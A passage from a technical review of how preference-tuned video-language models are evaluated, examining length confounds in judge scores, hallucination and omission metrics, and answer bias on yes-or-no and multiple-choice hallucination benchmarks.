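In the invented example, controlling for length removes 12 of the 14 points. As with the onion clip, the judge could have given those 12 points for padding or for true details that the SFT model left out. The only way to tell is to check the statements against the video.

Evidence from image captions suggests that extra words are more likely to be useful in short texts than in long ones. *CaptionQA* (2025) measured how useful captions of different lengths were for answering questions about an image. Increasing the average length from 21 words to 317 improved the results by 33.8%, while going from 317 to 471 added only 0.35%. The longest lip-gloss answer from Ahn and colleagues' model was well under 317 words. But extra words may stop being useful much sooner in an answer to one narrow question than in a description of a whole image.

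The remaining 2 points also need checking, because they could come from fewer false statements, more confident wording, or invented detail that replaced filler. The tuned model's improvement in accuracy might be worth less than 2 points, or more than 14 if the judge penalised padding.

Controlling for length can also affect correctness and hallucination results differently. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) examined vision-language models trained on more carefully selected data. At equal output length, they were correct about 17.6 percentage points more often than the comparison models, so length doesn't explain that gain. In image captioning, one of these models wrote 59% less text and made 19% fewer hallucinated mentions per caption. The researchers attribute the drop in hallucinations to brevity, because the model's individual claims were no better grounded.

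### Confidence, fluency and other traits

Controlling length leaves other kinds of style alone, and penalising length during training can make them worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama text model by reinforcement learning against a reward model, with and without a penalty for each token. The strongest penalty had these effects:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
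|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on free-text trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty controlled answer length as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because removing the reward for one trait made the model rely more on another. One likely reason is that hedges add words, so a length penalty discourages them. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so that test alone would not have revealed the problem.

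The experiment used text, and there appears to be no equivalent for video, but it is still a warning for developers who add a length penalty to video DPO and then report only length and judge scores. Lamparth and colleagues point out that length-controlled AlpacaEval doesn't report changes in other traits. They recommend measuring at least length, confidence, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and correctness in the trained model's own answers. None of the 30 published works they surveyed on correcting such biases reported enough to show that one bias had been removed without another replacing it.

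Evaluators can control for several traits at once by adding them to the regression. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) did this for votes on the group's Chatbot Arena. The regression included the differences between two responses in length and in the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. It divided each difference by the two responses' total, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between responses of 20 and 40 tokens than between responses of 500 and 520. Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, and lists had the next largest, at 0.031. After these adjustments, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th.

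When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. The votes were the same, so the higher coefficient probably included some of the effect of length, since longer responses tend to contain more lists. Similarly, if tuning made video answers both longer and more confident, the length coefficient in a regression on length alone could include some of the effect of confidence.

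Confidence and fluency are harder to count than words or lists, but a language model can label them. In Arena's *Sentiment Control*, Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the tone of each response from very negative to very positive, with instructions to ignore the content of the conversation. The regression then included tone and the number of emojis. For video answers, a model could label each answer as hedged or not and rate its fluency, without seeing the grade or the reference:

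$$g_{im}=\alpha_i+\tau T_m+\lambda\log_2 L_{im}+\kappa H_{im}+\rho F_{im}+\varepsilon_{im}$$

$H_{im}$ is 1 if the answer contains a hedge and 0 otherwise, and $F_{im}$ is its fluency rating. The coefficient $\kappa$ is the expected difference in grade between hedged and unhedged answers that are otherwise alike on these measures, and $\rho$ is the expected difference for each extra point of fluency. Now $\tau$ is the gain from tuning at equal length, hedging and fluency.

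This adjustment can also remove too much. A model that perceives the clip more accurately may write "I think" less often, so $\kappa$ could include some of the credit for better grounding. Both LMSYS and Arena warn that their analyses are observational and that style may be correlated with quality in ways they didn't measure. LMSYS proposes randomised trials as a next step. Such a trial could test hedging by having a judge grade each video answer with and without "I think", keeping everything else the same.

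### The closest results for video

No one appears to have published a length-controlled judge score for a DPO-tuned model that answers questions about video. Ahn and colleagues plotted their models' answer lengths but did not adjust the pass rates they reported for length. The closest available figures are for video captions and a different training method.

In *EVA-Cap*, Shi, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe both the sound and the images in a video. After supervised fine-tuning, they used a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which the model writes several captions for each video and learns from how their rewards compare. One reward measured how many events from a reference caption appeared in the model's caption. In a smaller run with this reward, the average caption grew from 633 to 748 tokens and covered substantially more events. The hallucination rate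 barely changed, from 8.2 to 8.1 per 1,000 tokens.

These figures imply that the average number of hallucinations per caption rose from about 5.2 to 6.1. The model therefore wrote more without becoming less reliable per token, but it didn't learn to make fewer false statements.

The researchers also tried adding a reward for precision, the share of a caption's events that the reference supports.

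| Reward | Average tokens | Hallucination rate | Hallucinations per 1,000 tokens | Missed events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage only | 748.2 | 17.7% | 8.1 | 19.0% |
| Coverage and precision | 624.5 | 16.2% | 8.9 | 20.9% |

With the precision reward, the model hallucinated less by one measure and more by the other. Dividing by length favors padded answers, because harmless filler lowers the number of hallucinations per 1,000 tokens without removing any.

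Shi, Hou and colleagues also compared their final model, EVA-Cap, with another captioner, DiaDem, within length bands. EVA-Cap had the higher hallucination rate overall (17.0% against 15.5%), but the lower rate for captions under 700 tokens (17.4% against 18.6%) and for those from 700 to 1,000 (16.8% against 17.7%). Its rate was higher only for captions over 1,000 tokens (17.0% against 14.9%), which must have made up most of DiaDem's output, since DiaDem's overall rate is close to its rate for that band. Because the two captioners are different systems, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning. Comparing EVA-Cap with its own SFT version within length bands would come closer, but the paper doesn't include that analysis.

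## Counting false statements and omissions in video descriptions

Evaluators can also count a model's false statements directly instead of giving an overall grade. *ARGUS* (Rawal, Shirkavand et al., 2025) does this for 23 video models, including one model with and without DPO. Each model described 500 videos averaging 26 seconds, and GPT-4o checked every sentence against a description that people had written or corrected. *ARGUS* also scores omissions, because a model could otherwise avoid all false statements by writing nothing.

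### How ARGUS scores a description

GPT-4o reads the two descriptions without seeing the video. For each sentence of the model's description, it records three things:

- the type of sentence, which is a summary, a visual description (a static detail such as a colour) or a dynamic action
- a verdict, which is "entailed" if the human description supports the sentence, "contradictory" if it conflicts with it, and "undetermined" if it does neither
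- the line of the human description that the verdict rests on

Any sentence that the human description doesn't entail gets a 1-point penalty. "She adds garlic" would be penalized even if the human description of the onion clip never rules garlic out, whereas a judge with a one-word reference would probably accept it. According to the appendix to *ARGUS*, about two thirds of the hallucinations were undetermined sentences and a third were contradictions.

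Correct actions are also penalized if they come in the wrong order. Suppose the human description has the woman chop the onion, tip it into the pan and then lift the cat down, but the model's description puts the cat first. Lifting the cat down is then out of order with both other actions, and each out-of-order pair adds 0.1 points, for a penalty of 0.2. An algorithm looks for the matching of sentences that gives the lowest total penalty, so that one bad match doesn't make correct sentences look out of order. Order penalties make up only 1% to 4% of the total, so order hardly affects the results.

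Longer descriptions have more chances to lose points. Rawal and colleagues therefore divide the total by the maximum possible cost:

$$\text{hallucination cost}=100\cdot\frac{\text{total cost}}{(n-d)+0.1\cdot\frac{d(d-1)}{2}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of sentences and $d$ is the number of entailed dynamic actions. The maximum is for the case where the $d$ actions are in exactly reverse order and each remaining sentence receives a penalty of one full point.

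To count omissions, GPT-4o reverses the comparison and checks each sentence of the human description against the model's. A sentence counts as omitted if the model's description doesn't support it. The human descriptions are about twice as long as the average model's, which helps explain why most models omit more than they hallucinate.

Twenty-six graduate students compared GPT-4o's verdicts with the videos, reviewing three or four clips each, and agreed with 91.26% of the verdicts on average. They saw each verdict before giving their opinion, which may have raised the agreement. In about 8 of every 100 sentences, GPT-4o marked a hallucination but the students considered the sentence true. The reverse happened in fewer than 1 in 100. Most of the disputed sentences described static details that a human description easily leaves out, such as a flower in the background.

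Most of the "human" descriptions also began as GPT-4o drafts that people corrected, so they may still lack some details that GPT-4o missed. The use of GPT-4o as the judge matters less, because four other language models ranked the video models in much the same order (correlations of at least 0.92 with GPT-4o's ranking).

### The same model with and without DPO

LLaVA-NeXT-Video had a hallucination cost of 59%, and its DPO version had a cost of 45%, the lowest of any open model and close to GPT-4o's 44%. When Rawal and colleagues resampled or reworded the request for four other models on 50 clips, the costs varied by about 3 points or less, so chance is unlikely to explain a 14-point difference.

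The DPO version also had an omission cost of 85%, compared with about 60% for Gemini-2.0-Flash. Rawal and colleagues suggest that the tuned model "plays it safe" by avoiding uncertain content, and so misses important details. If they are right, DPO reduced false statements partly by making the model say less, which is the opposite of the concern that tuning raises scores by making answers longer. Such a model would describe the onion going into the pan without inventing garlic, but it would also fail to mention the cat in the video.

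The evidence that DPO caused the omissions is weak, though. The paper shows the untuned model's omission cost and the length of both models' descriptions only as the positions and sizes of points in a chart, without printing the numbers. The 85% figure therefore shows that the tuned model leaves out a lot, but not that it leaves out more than before tuning.

Another test suggests that LLaVA-NeXT-Video omitted a lot anyway. In *NOAH*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) spliced a clip from one video into another and had models describe the result. LLaVA-NeXT-Video, which they don't label as the DPO version, left out 71% of the events in the original videos. About 51% of the events it described were hallucinations.

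The fall from 59% to 45% is also hard to convert into a number of false sentences. In the formula, correct actions add very little to the maximum cost, while correct static details and summaries add a full point each. Two descriptions with equally many false sentences can therefore have very different costs, as in this invented example:

| Ten-sentence description | False sentences | Correct actions | Other correct sentences | Maximum cost | Hallucination cost |
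|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More action | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6.6 | 61% |
| More static detail | 4 | 1 | 5 | 9.0 | 44% |

Replacing three correct actions with three correct static details lowers the cost slightly more than DPO did, without changing the number of false sentences. A cautious model might well make this switch, since static details are easier to describe than actions. The paper breaks down errors by sentence type only in a chart and doesn't report how many correct sentences of each type the models wrote, so it is unclear whether DPO changed the mix of actions and static details.

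Safe filler can also lower the cost. The judge is instructed to accept a statement that something stayed the same, or that an aeroplane is large, even if the human description doesn't mention it. A sentence such as "The lighting remains constant throughout" adds nothing to the cost but raises the maximum by a point. The false alarms that the students noticed, by contrast, raise the cost for a model that mentions true background details. If DPO made the model mention fewer such details, part of the improvement would come from dropping true statements.

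A model can score better on hallucination even after losing most of its visual information. *Sink-Token-Aware Pruning for Fine-Grained Video Understanding in Efficient Video LLMs* (2026) tested methods that discard 90% of the visual tokens, the units in which a model receives the frames. One method, FastVid, lowered the hallucination cost from 55.1% to 51.5% without any training to make the model more truthful, but it raised the omission cost from 73.3% to 79.0%. Another method, VisionZip, raised both costs, so discarding visual tokens doesn't reliably reduce hallucination.

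More visual information can reduce both hallucinations and omissions. When Lee and colleagues gave LLaVA-NeXT-Video 32 frames instead of 8, its rate of hallucinated events fell from 43% to 34% and its rate of omitted events fell from 53% to 48%. (These rates come from a separate experiment, so they differ from the ones above.) If DPO improves grounding, it should also lower both rates, or at least lower the hallucination rate without raising omissions. The untuned model's omission cost would show whether it did. Rawal and colleagues plotted that cost, so they must have the number.

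The comparison uses two existing versions of the model released by the LLaVA project. Attributing the whole difference to DPO assumes that the developers changed nothing else between them.

### Length and errors across the 23 models

Models that wrote longer descriptions didn't do much worse. Across the 23 models, average length had a correlation of 0.32 with hallucination cost and 0.09 with omission cost. With so few models, even 0.32 could easily be due to chance. The near-zero correlation with omission cost is perhaps more surprising, because a longer description has room to cover more of the video, but evidently many models used that room for something else.

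These correlations are across different models, so they don't show what happens when tuning makes one model write more. The models differ in architecture, size and training data, which could hide an effect of length.

Hallucination and omission costs correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.65. Weaker models tended to do badly on both, so a model doesn't have to give up completeness to become more accurate. General ability isn't a reliable guide to hallucination either. *Beneath the Scores* (2026) found that the system with the best results on two tests of video understanding did poorly on two hallucination tests.

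### When the rate falls but the count rises

Suppose an SFT model describes a video in 10 statements, of which 4 are false. After preference tuning, it writes 20 statements, of which 6 are false. The hallucination rate has fallen from 40% to 30%, but the description contains two more false statements. It also contains 14 true statements instead of 6.

Both numbers are correct, and which one matters depends on the use. The tuned model is less likely to mislead someone who checks a single detail, but it exposes someone who relies on the whole description, such as a blind viewer, to more errors. A lower error rate alone is weak evidence that tuning made the model hallucinate less. The tuned model might have repeated its original 10 statements, errors included, and added 10 easier ones with only 2 errors, which would lower its rate without correcting any of the original mistakes.

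Lee and colleagues report two measures of hallucination in a case that involves model size, not tuning: the average share of a description's events that are hallucinated, and the share of descriptions with at least one hallucinated event.

| Model | Events hallucinated | Descriptions with at least one hallucination | Original events omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 22.3% | 67.0% | 37.3% |
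| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion parameters | 22.3% | 73.6% | 20.2% |

The larger model was no less accurate per event and covered much more of the video, yet more of its descriptions contained an error, probably because each extra event it describes is another chance to be wrong. Shi and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained EVA-Cap, and they attribute its higher overall hallucination rate largely to longer and more complete descriptions.

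*video-SALMONN 2* avoids some of the confusion by dividing the numbers of hallucinated and missing events by the number of events in the reference. Harmless filler and easy additions therefore can't dilute either rate. If the reference in the invented example listed 20 events, the hallucination rate would rise from 20% to 30%. If each true statement covered a different event, the missing rate would fall from 70% to 30%. Reporting both rates shows the trade-off between hallucinations and omissions.

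### Event counts for other preference-tuned models

By that measure, compared with the visual model it started from, the final video-SALMONN 2 model had a rate of missed events more than 13 percentage points lower and a hallucination rate more than 14 points lower. It therefore didn't reduce hallucination by saying less. But the final model had also gone through other training stages before DPO, so the improvement can't all be attributed to DPO. The developers also chose the preference pairs using much the same counts that the test uses.

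*Tarsier* (2024) introduced a similar scorer, AutoDQ, and DREAM-1K, a set of 1,000 short clips with human descriptions. The clips average 8.9 seconds and 6.3 events. A language model extracts the events from the video model's description and from the human one, then checks each list against the other description. Recall is the share of the human description's events that the video model's description supports. Precision is the share of the video model's events that the human description supports. An invented event therefore lowers precision even if it contradicts nothing, which was not true of the claim lists that Shaar and colleagues used.

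On DREAM-1K, the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO had a precision of 35.7% and a recall of 20.5%. Gemini 1.5 Pro was only slightly more precise, at 37.6%, but its recall was much higher, at 34.8%. The DPO model may be leaving out details to avoid false claims, but preference tuning isn't necessarily the reason for its low recall. Video-LLaVA, which has had no preference tuning, had a precision of 28.1% and a recall of 16.0%, so its recall was just as low relative to its precision. *Tarsier* doesn't test the 34-billion-parameter model without DPO.

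*Tarsier2* (2025) compares a model before and after DPO. Each preference pair consists of a preferred description of the original clip and a rejected description of a corrupted version, with segments swapped or reversed, frames dropped, or only half of the clip kept. Swapping and reversing were meant to produce mistakes about order, and the other two changes to produce omissions. AutoDQ then scored both descriptions, and a pair was kept only if the preferred one was at least as good on both precision and recall, and better overall by a set margin. This rule prevents a description from winning by inventing events or leaving out true ones.

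They also trained versions that each lacked one part of this recipe. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall. The hallucination score averages two tests, and higher is better. One test uses yes-or-no questions, and in the other, GPT-4 answers questions using only the model's description.

| Version | DREAM-1K F1 | Hallucination score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 40.8 | 71.9 |
| DPO, full recipe | 42.0 | 74.0 |
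| DPO, both descriptions from the original video | 41.5 | 72.9 |
| DPO, no AutoDQ filter | 40.5 | 74.2 |

AutoDQ both selects the training pairs and grades DREAM-1K, much as one version of GPT-3.5 did both jobs for LLaVA-Hound-DPO. Without the AutoDQ filter, the DPO model's F1 was slightly lower than the SFT model's, so the F1 gain depends on the filter and could come partly from learning what AutoDQ rewards. The hallucination score is better evidence that DPO improved grounding, because it rose by about two points with or without the filter. Most of that rise disappears when ordinary pairs replace those made with corrupted videos, so the corrupted videos appear to matter.

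The F1 gain of 1.2 points could come from higher precision, higher recall or both, but *Tarsier2* doesn't report either figure for the SFT model. It also doesn't report the length of the descriptions before and after preference tuning. The final model has 42.8% precision and recall above 40%, so the two are closer together than they are for LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO.

*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) found that the human descriptions in DREAM-1K occasionally contain hallucinations and often omit plainly visible camera movement. One description calls multicoloured hair "green". A model that described the hair or the camera movement correctly could therefore score lower on precision, and DPO with the AutoDQ filter could teach a model to leave out such details if the references used for filtering have the same gaps.

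### Why later statements are more often false

The trade-off between hallucination and omission may depend partly on when a model stops writing. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) had three image models describe 500 photographs and recorded each object's relative position in the description. Hallucinated objects clustered towards the end.

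Zheng and colleagues attribute hallucinations to a model running out of things it can recognise but continuing to write to make the description coherent and complete, filling the gap with objects that seem likely. When they cropped each photograph to about the central third, hallucinations came earlier in the descriptions. Hallucinations also came earlier when the prompt already described part of the image and asked for other details, and earlier still as the prompt described more. The researchers conclude that length itself isn't the cause, contrary to the common explanation that errors build up as the text gets longer.

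The cropping result supports this better than the prompt result. A model that continues a partial description is in effect already partway through a longer one, so errors could build up from there, and cropping the photograph avoids that problem. The researchers also asked about each photograph in five ways. On average, only about 30% of the hallucinated mentions were of objects that appeared in just one of the five responses. The rest recurred, which would be unlikely if they were random slips late in a text.

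If video models behave in the same way, preference tuning could change the hallucination rate without changing the model's visual perception. A model that learned to stop after describing the obvious events would leave out the statements most likely to be false, while one that learned to write more would add them. But stopping early probably doesn't fully explain a lower rate. In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, matching the tuned models' length reproduced only a small part of their improvement. An early error can also lead to later ones, as with the finish line in Ahn and colleagues' long-jump example.

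Lee and colleagues think that a similar pressure towards a coherent story causes video models to omit events as well as hallucinate them. When they spliced an unrelated clip into a video, the share of hallucinated events rose from 48.3% to 52.3% for Video-LLaVA and from 46.3% to 47.9% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video. LLaVA-NeXT-Video also omitted 83.0% of the inserted clip's events, compared with 68.4% when it was given the clip alone. However, it received eight frames of the clip alone and only one in the combined video, which could explain the extra omissions without any such pressure.

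Preference pairs could strengthen this tendency if labellers favour descriptions that read as a smooth narrative. No one appears to have tested this for video, or to have compared where false statements fall in a video model's descriptions before and after DPO. A simple first test would be to score only the first five sentences of each model's descriptions. If the tuned model made fewer false statements there too, that reduction could not be explained by its descriptions ending sooner.

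## Yes-or-no and multiple-choice tests of tuned models

*ARGUS* and AutoDQ still need a language model to compare two texts. A fixed-format test doesn't, because the video model answers yes, no or a letter, and the evaluator checks that against a key. If the question about the onion clip is "Does the woman add garlic?", the correct answer is no, and adding fluent sentences about frying doesn't raise the score. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 19 benchmarks for video hallucination, 15 of which include questions of this kind.

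Preference tuning could still change a score by changing how a model states its choice. In *EventHallusion* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024), the scoring checks only the first word of the answer, so "It seems she doesn't" counts as wrong. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) traces one gap in scores to answer format, since 562 of 868 predictions were a letter in brackets, which the official scoring rules don't accept.

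### Why VideoHallucer asks questions in pairs

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built *VideoHallucer* from 1,800 yes-or-no questions about 948 videos. Each basic question, whose answer is yes, is paired with a misleading question whose answer is no. For a video about beef tacos, the basic question asks whether to drain off the fat and move the meat to a bowl, and the misleading one asks whether to fill the shells and top them with sour cream, cheese and lettuce, a usual step in making tacos that the video doesn't show. A model earns credit for a pair only if it gets both questions right.

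The pairing matters because many models lean towards one answer. Over 100 pairs, a model that always says yes gets all 100 basic questions right and all 100 misleading ones wrong. Its accuracy per question is 50%, but it scores zero on pairs. A model that always says no also scores zero. If a model ignores the video and says yes with probability $p$, its expected score on pairs is

$$p(1-p)$$

If a model ignores the video and says yes with probability $p$, independently on each question, it gets both questions in a yes/no pair right with probability $p(1-p)$. This is highest at $p=0.5$, where it equals 25%. Such a model would score only 9% if it said yes 90% of the time, but 21% if it said yes 70% of the time. Pairing therefore removes the reward for always giving the same answer, but a model can still raise its score by making its answers less one-sided.

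### VideoHallucer scores after two kinds of preference tuning

*VistaDPO* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two video models, Video-LLaVA and PLLaVA, in three versions each: untuned, tuned with the LLaVA-Hound recipe, and tuned with the paper's own method. That method uses about 7,200 question-answer pairs in which the rejected answers contain hallucinations. It also trains the model to tell the right video from an unrelated one, the relevant clip from an irrelevant one, and a key frame from a copy with the important object masked.

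The last column below shows the score on pairs that random answers would get with the same share of yeses as the tested model's answers, calculated with the formula for a blind model.

| Model | Basic | Misleading | Both right | Random answers, same share of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA, untuned | 95.1% | 20.3% | 17.8% | 11.0% |
| Video-LLaVA, Hound recipe | 83.4% | 43.0% | 29.5% | 20.9% |
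| Video-LLaVA, VistaDPO | 98.2% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 22.1% |
| PLLaVA, untuned | 75.1% | 55.5% | 38.1% | 24.0% |
| PLLaVA, Hound recipe | 69.3% | 58.1% | 36.2% | 24.7% |
| PLLaVA, VistaDPO | 82.5% | 72.1% | 57.8% | 24.7% |

With the Hound recipe, Video-LLaVA's score on pairs rose by 11.7 points, but its accuracy on basic questions fell by the same amount. The model had become more likely to answer no, even when the right answer was yes. Its share of yes answers dropped from about 87% to 70%, a change that would by itself raise the score of a model that couldn't see the videos by almost 10 points. Most of the gain could therefore come from answering yes less often rather than from recognizing more of what the videos show.

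PLLaVA started with a much smaller bias, so it had little room to improve this way. The Hound recipe lowered its score on pairs by 1.9 points, but with about 900 pairs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

VistaDPO's gains are harder to explain by answer bias, because both models improved on both basic and misleading questions, which a shift towards yes or no can't produce. The training data seem to account for much of the improvement. When Huang, Chen and colleagues trained Video-LLaVA with ordinary DPO on their own preference pairs, it scored 95.4% on basic questions, 50.8% on misleading ones and 38.1% on question pairs. It answered yes about as often as the Hound-tuned version but scored 8.6 points higher on question pairs. But their data target the same kinds of error as *VideoHallucer*, such as wrong objects, relations and order of events, so some of the improvement may reflect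 practice with similar questions.

The researchers also masked parts of the videos and measured how far each model's log-likelihoods shifted. The shift should be large if a model relies on the video. It averaged 1.86 for untuned Video-LLaVA, 1.26 for the Hound-tuned version and 3.85 for VistaDPO. This result also gives no sign that Hound tuning made Video-LLaVA rely more on the video.

The untuned scores are identical to those on the official *VideoHallucer* leaderboard, so Huang, Chen and colleagues may have copied them and run only the tuned models. That would weaken the comparison because scores for the same model vary between papers. Untuned Video-LLaVA gets 16.8% on pairs in *Enhancing Video Representations with Spatiotemporal-Semantic Residual to Mitigate Hallucinations* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), but Cai and colleagues report 27.9%, almost as high as the score VistaDPO reports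 after tuning with the Hound recipe.

The Hound-tuned Video-LLaVA also averages 70.8% on the three judged sets with one-word references, almost the same as the published LLaVA-Hound-DPO. The two are probably the same model. If so, its gains over plain Video-LLaVA include the effect of the earlier training on captions and questions. The PLLaVA comparison doesn't have this problem, since LLaVA-Hound-DPO isn't built on PLLaVA.

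### The same models under a judge

Huang, Chen and colleagues also report judged pass rates for all six versions. The table shows each version's change from the untuned model, in percentage points.

| Tuned model | MSVD-QA | MSRVTT-QA | TGIF-QA | ActivityNet-QA | VideoHallucer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA, Hound recipe | +8.9 | +11.2 | +13.0 | −4.4 | +11.7 |
| PLLaVA, Hound recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 | +2.4 | −1.6 | −1.9 |
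| Video-LLaVA, VistaDPO | +13.5 | +17.9 | +25.7 | +9.7 | +36.5 |
| PLLaVA, VistaDPO | +9.8 | +18.2 | +6.8 | +2.8 | +19.7 |

VistaDPO raises both judged and fixed-format scores. Longer or smoother answers can't produce the gain on paired questions, so the tuning must have improved something else, and a better grasp of the videos would also raise the judged scores. Some of the judged gain could still come from style, because the same training could have changed how the answers are written. The sizes of the two gains can't be compared, since a point on MSVD-QA and a point on *VideoHallucer* measure different things.

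For PLLaVA with the Hound recipe, the pass rate rose on three of the four judged sets, by as much as 11.1 points, but the score on pairs didn't rise. This pattern would be expected if the judge rewarded a change in style. It would also appear if the model had improved at naming the main activity in a clip, which the one-word sets test, but not at rejecting false suggestions.

A simple preference for detail doesn't explain the higher pass rates well. On the five-aspect grades that Maaz and colleagues introduced, the Hound recipe lowered the grade for detail from 2.9 to 2.7 for Video-LLaVA and from 2.9 to 2.8 for PLLaVA. If style raised the pass rates, it may have done so through qualities such as directness or wording that matched the references. The paper doesn't report answer lengths, which would help to test this.

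### EventHallusion's two parts give opposite results

*EventHallusion* has 409 yes-or-no questions and 302 judged descriptions, and some papers combine the results. Cai and colleagues, for example, report a single average, which can hide conflicting results on the two parts.

The yes-or-no questions come in three groups:

- In the first, something rare happens throughout the video, and the question suggests a more common event. In one video, a car drives along a pedestrian crossing while people stand in the traffic lane, and the question asks whether the car is in the lane.
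- In the second, the video mixes common and rare events. Some questions ask whether a common event fills the entire video, and others ask whether anything unexpected happened.
- In the third, an ordinary video comes with a question about something that didn't happen.

For the descriptions, the model writes freely about videos from the first two groups, and GPT-4o decides whether the result matches the true event.

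| Model | Rare events | Mixed events | Misleading questions | All yes-or-no | Judged descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA, untuned | 30.7% | 57.5% | 41.2% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| Video-LLaVA, Hound recipe | 35.9% | 15.5% | 63.7% | 33.3% | 9.5% |
| Video-LLaVA, VistaDPO | 50.9% | 62.2% | 95.1% | 67.2% | 12.1% |
| PLLaVA, untuned | 45.6% | 58.5% | 81.4% | 60.6% | 6.1% |
| PLLaVA, Hound recipe | 47.4% | 24.9% | 83.3% | 45.7% | 9.8% |
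| PLLaVA, VistaDPO | 55.3% | 62.2% | 97.1% | 68.9% | 12.7% |

The Hound recipe lowered overall yes-or-no accuracy by 12.6 points for Video-LLaVA and 14.9 for PLLaVA, entirely because of the mixed videos. A greater tendency to answer "no" would explain this for Video-LLaVA. The right answer is "no" in the first and third groups, where the model improved, but "yes" when the question asks whether anything unexpected happened. A model that always answered "no" would score 100% on the misleading questions.

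The same explanation is less convincing for PLLaVA. Its share of yes answers on *VideoHallucer* fell only from about 60% to 56%, yet its accuracy on the mixed videos fell by 33.6 points. Perhaps the tuned model began its replies to the question about unexpected events with a description instead of yes or no, which the first-word rule would count as wrong. The raw replies would show whether it did, but *VistaDPO* doesn't include them.

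The judged descriptions moved the other way, improving slightly with the Hound recipe, although the text of the paper says they got worse. The gain was about 6 more successful descriptions out of 302 for Video-LLaVA and about 11 for PLLaVA. For the rare-event videos, the prompt tells GPT-4o to check only the event and the action, and to ignore particular objects and the setting. A longer description therefore has more chances to mention the right event and isn't penalized for invented objects. This part of *EventHallusion* thus has the length confound that the yes-or-no part avoids, so a gain in it isn't evidence of fewer false statements.

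### LLaVA-NeXT-Video, HAVEN and VidHalluc

Few other fixed-format results compare a preference-tuned model with its untuned version. The *VideoHallucer* leaderboard includes the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO, which got 32.0% of pairs right, but not the model without DPO. Gao, Zhao and colleagues report 38.0% for the untuned model, while Cai and colleagues report 26.4%. Depending on which figure one uses, DPO either lowered the score by 6 points or raised it by about 6.

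The bias towards yes or no may be more informative. The leaderboard reports a model's share of yes answers minus the correct share. This is −0.04 for LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO, a slight bias towards no, while Gao, Zhao and colleagues measured 0.15 for the untuned model. The gap between the two resembles the shift in the Hound-tuned Video-LLaVA, but the DPO model saw 4 frames per video and the untuned one 16, so DPO may not be the cause.

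*Exploring Hallucination of Large Multimodal Models in Video Understanding* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) presents HAVEN, a benchmark of 6,497 questions. Roughly half are yes-or-no, a fifth are multiple-choice and the rest are short-answer. Each yes-or-no question has two versions with opposite answers, and each multiple-choice question has three versions with the right answer under a different letter. GPT-4o-mini grades the replies, so the usual doubts about judges apply to the short answers.

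The researchers trained LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO on about 5,000 examples of written-out reasoning, then ran another round of DPO on 3,000 pairs in which people had corrected the reasoning. Accuracy rose from 45.25% to 52.90%, and the rate of inconsistent answers across versions of a question fell from 45.5% to 41.0%. However, the starting model had already been through DPO, although one table labels it LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B. Just prompting that model to reason step by step raised its accuracy to 49.56%, more than half of the gain. Without a score for the model between the two training stages, we can't tell how much the second round of DPO contributed.

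*VidHalluc* (Li, Im and Fazli, 2024) would suit a comparison of models before and after preference tuning, but its original results don't include any model both with and without it. The benchmark contains 5,002 videos and pairs clips that are similar in meaning but look different, with questions about actions, the order of events and changes of scene. The action questions are both yes-or-no and multiple-choice, and most models do much better on the multiple-choice ones, where they can compare options.

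### Right answers without the video

A model can also do well on a fixed-format test by guessing from the text. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, models without the video scored 6 to 28 points above chance on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Replacing each video with a black screen gave nearly the same results. Removing the question but leaving the options lowered accuracy to about chance, so the models were evidently picking the option that best fitted the question. *Video-Index* (2026) found 56.7% accuracy on Video-MME both without the video and with a single frame, and 70.2% with 32 frames.

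Two of the more encouraging results for preference tuning could come from models getting better at choosing between written options. One is the ISR-DPO model's ten-point lead over LLaVA-Hound-DPO on EgoSchema, which has the largest gap between blind accuracy and chance of the six benchmarks (about 48% against 20%). The other is the gain of almost four points that Shi and colleagues' DPO model made on Video-MME.

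Blind guessing doesn't rule out a real gain, since both versions of a model answer the same questions, but evaluators should also test both versions with a black screen. If the tuned model's advantage is just as large there, it didn't come from the video. Evaluators can also change the video instead of the question. *No Place to Hide* (2026) uses generated pairs of videos that have the same background and differ only in the detail or order of events being tested. A model that ignores the video can't tell the two apart.

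### Checking a fact and describing a scene

A model may correctly answer that there is a cat in the onion clip and still write that a dog jumped onto the counter when describing the scene. To describe it correctly, the model has to identify the animal without being given the word "cat". In *EventHallusion*, GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored close to each other on yes-or-no questions, at 76.5% and 80.4%, but GPT-4V's descriptions matched the true event 14.6% of the time, compared with 43.4% for Gemini's.

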